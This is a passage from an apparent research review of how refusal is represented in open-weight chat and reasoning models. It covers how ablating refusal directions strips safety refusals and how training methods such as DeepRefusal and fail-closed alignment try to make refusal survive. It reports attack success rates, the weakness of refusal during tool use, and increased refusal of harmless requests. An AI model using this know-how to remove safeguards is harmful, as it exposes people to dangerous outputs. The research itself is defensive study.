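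This objection depends on the length of the remaining vector. Wu and colleagues left it shorter than 1, although they note that the original implementation rescales it. With a length of 1, the same swap gives an output of 5, and the test no longer flags the third unit. But the rescaled test doesn't flag the dormant route either. This network's output depends on only one direction, so removing the part of any other direction that doesn't affect the output leaves that same direction. This small example is therefore not enough to determine whether the test is sound.

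Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 small is weak. They argue that an edit that reverses at most 4.2 percent of the choices has failed to find any relevant structure, and they report about 85 percent for a similar method on another task. Makelov and colleagues respond that one component among many should have only a modest effect. Both points are reasonable, but the effect on recalled facts in GPT-2 XL was much stronger, so the weak result on names is not the only evidence for dormant routes.

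### Requiring detection, steering and ablation

One proposal for safety probes would require a direction to pass three tests before anyone relies on it to control a behavior. The direction must detect the behavior. Adding or subtracting it must change the behavior steadily as the strength increases, and projecting it out must change how often the behavior occurs. An independent researcher applied these tests to 22 cases from four model families, covering refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

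The procedure computes the mean difference twice, once as usual and once after removing the direction along which activations vary most within each class. If the cosine between the two results is at least 0.80, it uses the ordinary mean difference. Otherwise, it uses the adjusted one. It then projects out the chosen direction at every token and raises an alarm if the behavior does not change reliably in the expected direction. It found a working direction in 17 of 22 cases and raised an alarm in the other 5.

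The adjustment mattered most for refusal in Gemma-2. Projecting out the ordinary mean difference raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while projecting out the adjusted one lowered it by 17. The suggested explanation is that the ordinary direction mostly reflected a correlate of refusal, such as formality, so removing it left the causal direction intact. This can't be right as stated, because projecting out the mean difference makes the two classes' averages equal along every direction, including the causal one, at least for the activations used to compute it. The signal may have survived at other tokens, or in a form that averages don't capture.

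The 22 cases are also a weak test of the procedure. The researcher chose the cutoff of 0.80 after seeing these cases, and none of them had a cosine between 0.55 and 0.92, so any cutoff in that range would have given the same results. The five alarms could hardly have been wrong, because the same ablation both raised them and served as the standard for judging them. They show that the directions tried did not work, but another direction or a larger subspace still might. The results appeared in an informal online post without peer review.

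Adding an ablation test still improves on steering alone, because it measures removal directly, but it does not show that the model normally uses the direction. In the three-unit network, v passes all three tests: it detects x perfectly, adding it changes the output in proportion to the amount added, and projecting it out makes the output 0. Jiang's objection also applies, because x is still readable from the edited units. The second unit reveals the dormant route, because it is 0 for every normal input but x/2 after the ablation. A researcher could look for similar signs in a language model by checking whether an edit pushes activations outside their normal range along directions that later layers read.

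## Refusal in released safety-tuned models

Researchers have studied refusal more than any other behavior keyed to a readable concept. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many chat models depended on a single direction. When they removed it, the models mostly answered harmful requests. This is the clearest known case of linear removability in real models. The study did not establish whether the direction represented harmfulness or only the decision to refuse. Later studies separated the two and found models and settings in which removal works less well.

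### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Chat models sometimes answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and these mistakes help distinguish recognizing harm from refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of mistake from three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2). They compared the models' activations on these requests with those on requests the models had handled correctly.

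At the end of the user's request, the activations grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered resembled harmful requests that it refused. Just before the reply began, the activations grouped by whether the model refused, so the harmful requests it answered resembled harmless ones.

Zhao and colleagues also used steering to test the difference between a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Adding either one makes a model refuse, so counting refusals does not distinguish them. They therefore gave the models harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked whether each request could cause harm. The correct answer is "No", which is also how a refusal would begin. Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the models toward "Yes", while adding the refusal direction still produced "No".

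Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran a similar test on two other models. Adding the harm direction reversed 33 percent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter test that used random directions as a control, the harm direction reversed none of Llama's replies. The evidence that this direction controls the model's judgment of harm is therefore much stronger for Qwen.

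If recognition and refusal are separate, refusal can disappear while recognition remains. Zhao and colleagues found that training models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harm signal. Some jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal signal more than the harm signal. A detector based on the harm signal matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model built to flag unsafe requests.

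How separate harmfulness and refusal appear depends on where researchers measure them. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction later on. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, measured both just before the reply and found cosines between 76 and 97 percent of the maximum that measurement noise would allow. An edit that targets a "harm direction" at that point may therefore mostly remove the decision to refuse.

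### Removing refusal from OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson tested removing refusal from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Ai2. Ablating the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 0.25 to 0.00 on a mixture of borderline and harmful requests. Linear probes still decoded moral content with 100 percent accuracy, and the model's score on 48 moral questions changed by about one question.

A model can stop refusing while still representing the information it would need to judge a request, so an edit that removes refusal has not necessarily removed the harm concept.

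The probes tested moral content in general, though, so refitting a probe for harmfulness would be a more direct check. The probes had also scored 100 percent at all 25 training checkpoints, so they could easily miss a partial loss. The edit was also unlikely to damage moral content, because only a tenth of the refusal direction's length lay in the subspace that Reblitz-Richardson used to represent that content. The moral questions are better evidence that the ability survived, because the model could have done worse on them.

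The checkpoints suggest why refusal was so easy to separate from moral content. Moral content was decodable long before Ai2 trained the model to refuse. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest equivalent in the model before that training, so the training seems to have added a mostly new signal.

To find out what the refusal signal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. One request might ask for help embezzling an employer's funds, and its partner for help managing them honestly. Swapping only the 16 main directions of moral content produced 24 percent of the full swap's change in the refusal signal and 66 percent of its change in the model's moral judgment. Swapping a single harm direction produced 33 percent of the change in refusal.

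Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend more on a narrow harm signal than on general moral content. The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper's confidence interval for a closely related comparison runs from −0.07 to 0.39.

### Results that differ between model families

The same kind of ablation had different results in three model families. Reblitz-Richardson measured refusal on harmful requests that had played no part in finding the direction:

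| Model | Harmful requests refused, before → after | Accuracy on moral questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

Refusal in Llama meets neither part of the definition of linear removability, since the edit left about half of the refusals in place and reduced the model's accuracy on moral questions. Random ablations of the same size left that accuracy at about 75 percent, so general disruption does not explain the drop. At half strength, the edit had already lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, while Llama still refused 90 percent of harmful requests.

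Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that refusal in Llama depends on moral content more broadly. In the swapping test, the moral directions produced 85 percent of the change in Llama's refusal signal and 79 percent of the change in its moral judgment. If the refusal direction also carries information that Llama uses for moral questions, removing it should damage both refusal and moral judgment. The explanation fits the results, but the models differ in many other ways, and three models are too few to establish a rule.

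Even in OLMo-3, removal depended on the form of the edit. Another form of ablation along the refusal direction raised refusals from 62 to 78 out of 100 harmful requests. It changed 33 answers into refusals and 17 refusals into coherent answers. Ablating random directions caused no such changes, so the refusal direction clearly affected the model's decisions.

The projection may have left refusal active for some requests, as in the constructed network with a threshold at −0.5, but the cause is unknown. Anyone who claims that a behavior is linearly removable should therefore specify both the direction and the edit that removed it.

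### Reasoning models

GPT-OSS-20B is the clearest exception to the single-direction finding. Reblitz-Richardson tried removing three candidate directions, testing each on held-out requests that the model normally refuses. Removing the first coherently reversed 4 percent of refusals, and removing the second reversed none. Removing the third ended 88 percent, but only by making the output incoherent.

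In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) reported a more positive result for the same model. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and three smaller reasoning models that had been trained to imitate larger ones. Ablating a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four, though less reliably than in chat models without reasoning. It also typically lowered their scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30 percent. At the upper end, a score of 60 would fall to 42, so the ablation can substantially damage other abilities.

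The two results for GPT-OSS conflict less than they appear to. Compliance can increase without refusal ending, and a model that coherently reverses 4 percent of its refusals could still produce some striking examples. The studies also used different requests and scoring methods. Yamaguchi and colleagues graded how specific and convincing each answer was, while Reblitz-Richardson excluded incoherent answers. Testing the directions from both studies on the same requests, with the same rule for incoherent output, would show how much the results disagree.

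A chat model without reasoning must either refuse or answer from the start of its reply. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, and the decision can form during it. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated several chains of thought for each request and several answers for each chain. In all four models, compliance varied much less among answers that followed the same chain than among all answers to the same request. In GPT-OSS, the average standard deviation of the compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell to 0.003 once the chain was fixed.

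The models settled on complying or refusing at different points in their chains of thought. For one request to a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, two similar opening sentences led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS, the outcome usually settled more gradually. The researchers had selected requests whose outcomes varied a lot between chains, so decisions on typical requests may depend less on the wording.

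Written reasoning could help refusal survive a projection. Once a model has written that a request breaks the rules, those words become input to everything it writes next. The projection can remove one direction from the activations for those words, but the rest of their meaning may still lead to a refusal. The text would then be a redundant pathway to refusal, though neither study tested for this.

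### Conversation and tool use

The same model can also refuse less often when it acts through tools, for example by querying a database or modifying a file. Rodríguez and colleagues presented the same harmful requests as conversation and as tool use to eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The refusal rate was lower for tool use in all eight, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The largest drop was in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94.1 to 9.6 percent.

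Between 35 and 88 percent of the drop appeared as soon as the tools were visible, even though the researchers had told the models to reply in ordinary prose.

The models still represented harm during tool use. A direction fitted to conversations distinguished harmful from harmless tool-use requests with an AUROC between 0.758 and 0.913. But when the harm signal was equally strong, the models generally refused less often during tool use than in conversation. A probe can therefore give the same reading in two settings where the model behaves differently.

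One interpretation of the result is that tool use raises the cutoff for refusal, which would also make refusal easier to break. Suppose a harmful request gives h·w = 5, and the model refuses above 2 in conversation but above 4.5 during tool use. A partial ablation that removes 20 percent of the component leaves 4, so the model answers during tool use but still refuses in conversation. Preventing refusal in conversation would require removing at least 60 percent.

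Rodríguez and colleagues found this pattern when they ablated refusal directions at increasing strengths. When a model had originally refused a request in both settings, it stopped refusing at lower strengths in the tool-use setting than in the other. They call this evidence only suggestive, because an edit may target one setting more precisely than the other.

They also ran an automated search for changes in wording that would break refusals, which does not depend on any direction. With the same search budget in both settings, it succeeded more often during tool use in all seven models they tested this way:

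| Model | Refusals broken in conversation | Refusals broken during tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25% | 92% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 92% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0% | 20% |

The search had to use different target outputs in the two settings, so the comparison is not exact. Still, an edit that leaves conversational refusal mostly intact may remove much of a model's protection during tool use.

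### Many directions and one behavior

The claim that refusal depends on one direction also has a geometric challenge. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found whole regions of refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. By their definition, a refusal direction has to meet two conditions:

- Adding more of it makes refusal more likely.
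- Ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, without changing its normal behavior on harmless ones.

A concept cone is a set of directions that all meet both conditions. It consists of every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ in which the b's are perpendicular unit vectors, no λ is negative, and at least one λ is positive. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions and argue that refusal has a more complex structure than a single direction.

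The second condition implies that the directions in a cone are not backup routes to refusal. If b₂ could sustain refusal without b₁, ablating b₁ would not make the model answer. The following example compares two rules for refusal, where harmful requests have activation (1, 1) and harmless ones have (0, 0).

| The model refuses when | After ablating (1, 0) | After ablating (1, 1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
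| The two coordinates add up to more than 1.5 | The sum is 1, so it answers | The sum is 0, so it answers |
| Either coordinate exceeds 0.5 | The second is still 1, so it refuses | Both are 0, so it answers |

Under the first rule, every direction between the two axes is a refusal direction. If r = (cos θ, sin θ), with θ between 0 and 90 degrees, ablating r changes the sum for a harmful request from 2 to

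2 − (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 − sin 2θ.

This is never more than 1, so the model answers. Adding 2r to a harmless request gives a sum of at least 2, so the model refuses. The directions form a two-dimensional cone, even though refusal depends on only one number, the sum of the coordinates.

The second rule is a case of real redundancy. The direction (1, 0) passes the steering test but fails the ablation test, so by definition it is not a refusal direction. Many directions that are sufficient to cause refusal are therefore not backups. Cones in trained models meet the conditions only approximately, so some backup routes may remain, but the cones are not evidence of them.

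Wollschläger and colleagues also found refusal directions where intervening on one barely affected the others, and concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. This independence does not imply redundancy either. Under the first rule, ablating one coordinate does not change the other, but the model needs both to refuse.

The choice of direction affects how much removing refusal harms a model's other performance. The researchers compared the usual refusal direction with another that was about as effective in seven models. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, ablating the usual direction lowered scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points, while ablating the other lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4. Some of the damage in earlier experiments may therefore have come from the choice of direction rather than the loss of refusal.

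### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for instance because a request is incomplete or beyond their abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions for 11 categories of refusal in three chat models. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

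Adding the direction for almost any refusal category had a similar effect on how often the models refused. The refusals differed in style, such as a moral objection, an expression of confusion or a reminder that the model has no body. Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features: the categories share a core of refusal features, and each also has features that affect the style or relate to a particular subject. They conclude that steering acts as a single control over how much the model refuses.

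The steering results look so similar partly because the researchers pushed the models close to refusing everything. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions produced refusal rates of at least 92 percent on harmful requests and 93 percent on harmless ones. In one exception, adding the direction for incomplete requests to Qwen left its refusal rate on harmful requests unchanged at 50 percent.

Ablation exposed larger differences. Joad and colleagues report that removing the direction for safety refusals suppressed those refusals but left refusal rates of about 0.3 to 0.5 in several categories unrelated to safety. Their results on a pooled set of requests look worse:

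| Model | Refusals reversed by ablating one category's direction | Refusals reversed by ablating a direction common to all categories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.9 to 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 | 14.1 to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.0 to 14.1% | 81.1% |

In Gemma, ablating the main safety direction reversed only 1.8 percent of the pooled refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the ablation suppressed safety refusals. The common direction gives more consistent results. It accounts for most refusals in each model, but ablating it does not remove them all.

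The findings about cones and steering are therefore compatible. Many directions can control refusal because they all affect a shared signal, as in the example with the sum. Redundancy is more likely to be found in the refusals that survive ablation. Joad and colleagues mention a 2026 finding by Prakash and colleagues that some refusal features stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed. If those features can restore refusal on their own, they are backups, unlike the directions in a cone.

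### Models and sizes tested

| Study | Model families | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 | 7 to 8 billion |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 to 14 billion |
| Joad and colleagues | Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen | 7 to 9 billion |
| Reblitz-Richardson, main comparison | OLMo-3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-OSS | 7 to 20 billion |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distillations, Qwen3, GPT-OSS | 7 to 20 billion |
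| Rodríguez and colleagues | Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, Gemma 4, GPT-OSS | 8 to 70 billion |

All of these models have public weights, and only Rodríguez and colleagues tested any with more than 20 billion parameters. Joad and colleagues caution that models with 70 billion parameters or more may have more redundant circuits, so directions that act together in smaller models could act separately in these.

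## Refusal trained to survive removal

In many released chat models, projecting one direction out of the activations ends most refusals. This may happen with any behavior keyed to a linearly represented concept, or it may result from how developers train refusal. Ordinary safety training rewards a model for declining harmful requests only while its activations are intact, so one pathway is enough. Several research groups have changed the training and then tried to remove refusal. If a model still represents harmfulness linearly but keeps refusing after a projection, then linear representation alone does not make a behavior easy to remove.

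Refusal that survives the removal of one direction may still be removable along another, though. Suppose a model refuses when h·w exceeds 4, and a developer trains it to refuse even with w projected out. The model might learn to refuse when h·u exceeds 4, where u is perpendicular to w. Ablating w now does nothing, but ablating u ends every refusal, so refusal is as easy to remove as before. A researcher therefore has to estimate new directions on the trained model and try removing several together, in case refusal now depends on more than one. The researcher also needs to check that a linear probe can still decode harmfulness after training. If it can't, the experiment no longer tests a behavior keyed to a linearly decodable concept.

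### Training against the loss of one direction

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) trains a model to refuse even while its refusal direction is ablated. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that ReFAT cut the success rate of ablation on Llama-3-8B from 53 to 10 percent. That result needs independent confirmation. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results.

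Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a related method called DeepRefusal. They compute one mean-difference direction before training and keep it fixed. During fine-tuning, they ablate it at random, with a probability of 0.5 for each layer and again for each token within that layer, so the ablation affects about a quarter of the activations. They train the model to refuse despite the ablation and, in some examples, to recover from a reply that has already started to comply.

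They then ablated two directions in turn, the original and one re-estimated on the trained model. The figures are the share of harmful requests the model answered. "Recovery training" uses the half-compliant replies without ablation.

| Model | Added training | Original direction ablated | Re-estimated direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Recovery training | 76.6% | 77.7% |
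| Llama-3-8B | DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | Recovery training | 16.3% | 80.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| Gemma-7B | None | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-7B | DeepRefusal | 1.3% | 0.0% |

On Llama-2, recovery training mostly made the original direction obsolete, so testing only that direction would overstate how well the training protects refusal. DeepRefusal did better, but a new direction still removed more than a third of the protection there.

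Ablating the original direction is sometimes a harder test than ablating a re-estimated one, so a careful evaluation needs both. With Circuit Breakers, a defense that disrupts the activations behind harmful answers, Llama-3 answered 48.0 percent of requests after ablation of the original direction but only 1.2 percent after ablation of the re-estimated one.

Xie and colleagues also varied the ablation probability on Llama-3-8B:

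| Ablation probability in training | Original direction ablated | Re-estimated direction ablated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At 0.3, the model had learned to refuse without the original direction, but most of its refusals still depended on a single new one. At 0.5, ablating the new direction had little effect on refusals, but the model also refused more of the harmless requests, which came from benchmarks designed to provoke mistaken refusals.

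This is good evidence that training affects how easily removing one direction disables refusal, but weaker evidence about small subspaces. On Llama-3, Xie and colleagues also tried directions built in other ways, including some based on concept cones, and none produced harmful answers to more than 1.3 percent of requests. But they do not describe removing several directions together or report a harmfulness probe on the trained models.

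Puzzlingly, the protection nearly disappeared when they recomputed the direction throughout training, as ReFAT does. Ablating a re-estimated direction then let the model answer 75.8 percent of requests. They found that the recomputed directions were unstable, which may explain the result. Another possible cause is that a model can return to an old direction once training stops ablating it.

### Fail-closed alignment

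Coalson and Hong's method closes off that return. In engineering, a fail-closed system defaults to the safe state when a part breaks, and they want refusal to work the same way. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Search for a direction that makes the current model refuse when added and comply when ablated.
2. Add it to the list of directions found so far.
3. Project out the whole list, at every layer and token, whenever the model reads a harmful prompt.
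4. Fine-tune the model to refuse under that edit, while keeping its unedited answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

The list grows over ten rounds, so the model has to find a way to refuse that uses none of the earlier directions.

They trained Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and Qwen2.5 14B. The average success rate across six types of jailbreak prompt fell from 28.4 to 1.6 percent. However, one type still succeeded 21.5 percent of the time on Gemma-2 9B, and Llama-3 usually went on to comply if its reply already began with compliant words. Latent adversarial training, an older defense, lowered the average to 2.1 percent, and the difference between the two methods narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

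The 1.6 percent is only indirect evidence about projection, because these attacks change the prompt and don't edit the activations directly. Coalson and Hong connect the attacks to projection by showing that all six weaken the activation along the original refusal direction, by up to 83 percent.

Most of the cost to helpfulness was extra caution. These are averages over the five models:

| Measure | Before | After |
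|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests answered | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones answered | 92.4% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy on general benchmarks | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| Conversation score, out of 10 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

The second row doesn't show how much the models differed. Llama-2 fell from 72 to 46 percent and Gemma-2 9B from 100 to 76, while Qwen rose from 94 to 96. There were only 50 such requests, so small changes mean little.

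### Removing the learned directions

To test whether the pathways were redundant, Coalson and Hong removed the ten training directions from Llama-3 cumulatively, starting with the first alone. The share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 0 to only 1 percent with all ten removed. In a comparison model, whose training had ablated only the newest direction in each round, the share rose steadily from 0 to 97 percent.

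Adding the directions one at a time distinguished the two models much less clearly. In each model, five directions cut compliance with harmless requests below 80 percent. Both models therefore had several directions that could cause refusal, but only the fail-closed model could refuse without them.

The result for all ten directions is less impressive than it looks, because the last round of training rewarded the model for refusing under exactly that edit. A better test uses new directions. Coalson and Hong computed two refusal directions for each model, a mean difference and one found by optimization, and ablated them separately. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests answered, with the mean difference first:

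| Model | No added training | Latent adversarial training | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 66.5% / 63.5% | 7.0% / 3.0% | 1.0% / 2.5% | 1.5% / 0.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 92.0% / 93.0% | 51.5% / 23.5% | 16.0% / 37.5% | 0.0% / 17.0% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 91.0% / 93.0% | 56.5% / 37.0% | 0.0% / 22.0% | 0.0% / 1.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 60.0% / 44.0% | 0.0% / 0.5% | 9.0% / 6.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

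In the fail-closed Llama-3, removing one newly optimized direction weakened refusal more than removing all ten old ones together (17 percent against 1 percent), so the old directions were evidently somewhat obsolete. Still, no single new direction came close to ending refusal in any of the four fail-closed models, unlike in the original models. DeepRefusal looks weaker here than in its developers' tests on Llama-3, though the two studies used different prompts.

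Some evidence suggests that harmfulness stayed readable. In three fail-closed models, seven or eight of the ten training directions were reliably more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. By the theorem on linear erasure, a difference in average activation means that some linear probe beats a constant guess. That probe's accuracy is unknown, and the signal could reflect the decision to refuse rather than harmfulness itself. Coalson and Hong took these measurements without ablating anything, so the results do not show what remains readable after ablation.

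The last five directions in Llama-3 were barely active on any prompt. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have pushed refusal into nonlinear mechanisms, which would be a trained example of the nonlinear gating in the constructed networks. A simpler possibility is that no single direction controlled refusal by then, so the search for one found little.

### When refusal became more concentrated

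Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations and trains it to behave well anyway. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that it concentrated refusal in fewer dimensions in Llama-2-7B-chat. One might have expected it to spread refusal over more dimensions, because it doesn't single out a refusal direction.

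They paired 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones, took the activation difference for each pair, and calculated how much of the variation in these differences lay along the main directions. They then ablated each model's own mean-difference direction and counted the refusals that remained. For comparison, they trained another model with perturbations to its word embeddings instead of its fourth layer.

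| Training | Variation along the main direction | Variation along the next direction | Harmful requests still refused after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Disturbed embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Disturbed fourth layer | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent training made the model more vulnerable to ablation of its own direction. The confidence intervals for 16.9 and 20.4 percent overlap, so the safer conclusion is that the training did not help. This model's direction also removed refusals from the other two models more effectively than their own directions did.

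Most of the added concentration was in the second direction, which Abbas and colleagues did not remove. They also noticed that harmful and harmless activations looked less separate when plotted along two main axes. That plot is weak evidence about whether a probe can tell them apart, because a probe can use every dimension.

Coalson and Hong got very different results for the same base model, which answered at most 7 percent of harmful requests after ablation. They used another version of latent training, which chooses disturbances that bring out particular harmful replies, and they counted harmful answers rather than refusals. But the method did not reliably protect other models. Xie and colleagues found that Llama-3 still gave harmful answers to 91.0 percent of requests after ablation of a re-estimated direction. A model can evidently resist disturbances in general without resisting the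 loss of one particular direction.

### Repetitive and varied openings

According to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), refusal concentrates in so few directions partly because so many refusals in the training data start with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry".

The argument starts with the first token of the reply. If the training reply begins with token r, a small step of gradient descent on the last-layer activation moves it along

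w_r − Wp,

where w_r is the output vector for r, and Wp is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. If every refusal begins with the same token, every example pushes toward the same w_r. Different openings push in different directions.

Labunets measures concentration by stable rank, which is the total squared length of a set of vectors divided by the largest total squared length along any one direction. Stable rank is 1 if all the vectors point the same way, and m if they have equal lengths and are divided evenly among m perpendicular directions. For the openings themselves, stable rank is 1 divided by the most common opening's share.

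A small example shows why this could matter for removal. Suppose there are four equally common openings, each with its own coordinate. A harmful request activates the coordinate for the opening it leads to with strength 1, and harmless requests activate none. The mean difference is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and ablating it turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼). If the model refuses when any coordinate exceeds ½, it still refuses every harmful request, even though harmful and harmless requests now have the same mean. Ablating any single direction would leave some refusals in place, but ablating all four coordinates would end them.

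Labunets tested the idea by fine-tuning OLMo-2 1B, a small chat model, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each version used the same questions, but the number of different openings varied from 1 to 16. Labunets compared the versions once each refused about 60 percent of the questions. With more varied openings, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank, and ablating the mean difference removed fewer refusals.

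Every version learned to refuse the same questions, so the difference must come from the training replies rather than from the concept that triggers refusal. The experiment is therefore unusually informative about why refusal can be easy to remove, but it is small. Labunets estimated each direction on the same prompts used to test it, did not try removing several directions, and found that the effect of ablation peaked in a narrow window of training. Labunets thinks varied openings are unlikely to be a complete defense.

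A related approach trains models on longer refusals, which spreads the signal over more tokens. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports that ablation lowered refusal rates by at most 10 percent in models trained this way, compared with 70 to 80 percent in ordinary models.

### Safety built into pretraining

Developers can also start earlier, during pretraining. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) compares six versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2. One learned from unfiltered text and another only from text that a classifier had rated safe. The others added combinations of unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones, tags marking harmful content, and examples of refusal.

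The version with every ingredient lost the fewest refusals on 50 harmful prompts after the edit. The version with only safe and rewritten text refused the most prompts before the edit, but the edit removed many of those refusals. Adding either tags or examples of refusal to that text reduced the loss. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining methods spreads safety information more widely. They also call training on refusals alone fragile, but none of the six versions was trained on refusals alone.

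Their choice of direction makes the results hard to interpret. They subtracted each class's average from its activations, which removed the difference between the class means, and then took the direction of greatest remaining variation. In the earlier example h = (c + n, n), where c is harmfulness and n is formality, only formality would remain after the subtraction, and the procedure would choose (1, 1). Ablating that direction leaves (c/2, −c/2), which removes formality and keeps harmfulness perfectly readable. The edit did reduce refusals in several models, so it was not always irrelevant. But a model that kept refusing, such as Qwen3-14B, which lost no refusals, may have done so because the direction was poorly chosen.

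### How far the tests went

A good estimation method can still miss the refusal direction if it is applied at the wrong layer or token position. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) studied twelve models made from three base models, each with four random seeds in later training. Ablating a refusal direction doubled the rate of harmful answers in all twelve when the researchers chose the layer and position separately for each model. No single choice of layer and position passed the usual quality checks in every model. A hardened model that still refuses after ablation of a direction from one preset layer may therefore depend on a direction from another.

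| Training | Was harmfulness still linearly readable? | New directions estimated on the trained model? | Several directions removed together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed alignment | Probably, from differences in averages | Yes | Only the ten from training |
| DeepRefusal | No probe reported | Yes, in three of four models | Not reported |
| Latent adversarial training | No probe, only plots | Yes | No |
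| Varied openings | No probe reported | Yes, on the test prompts | No |
| Safety pretraining | No probe reported | Yes, but without the mean difference | No |

The last column matters most for linear removability. These studies cannot distinguish a hardened model that needs two directions removed from one that needs two hundred removed.

One of Coalson and Hong's experiments gives a rough idea of how much a larger edit would damage a model's other abilities, although they switched off neurons instead of projecting out directions. In three of the four original models they tested, switching off neurons associated with safety let at least 85 percent of attacks succeed and lowered benchmark accuracy by less than 8 percent. After fail-closed training, refusal could still be removed to that degree, but doing so lowered accuracy by about 19 percent.
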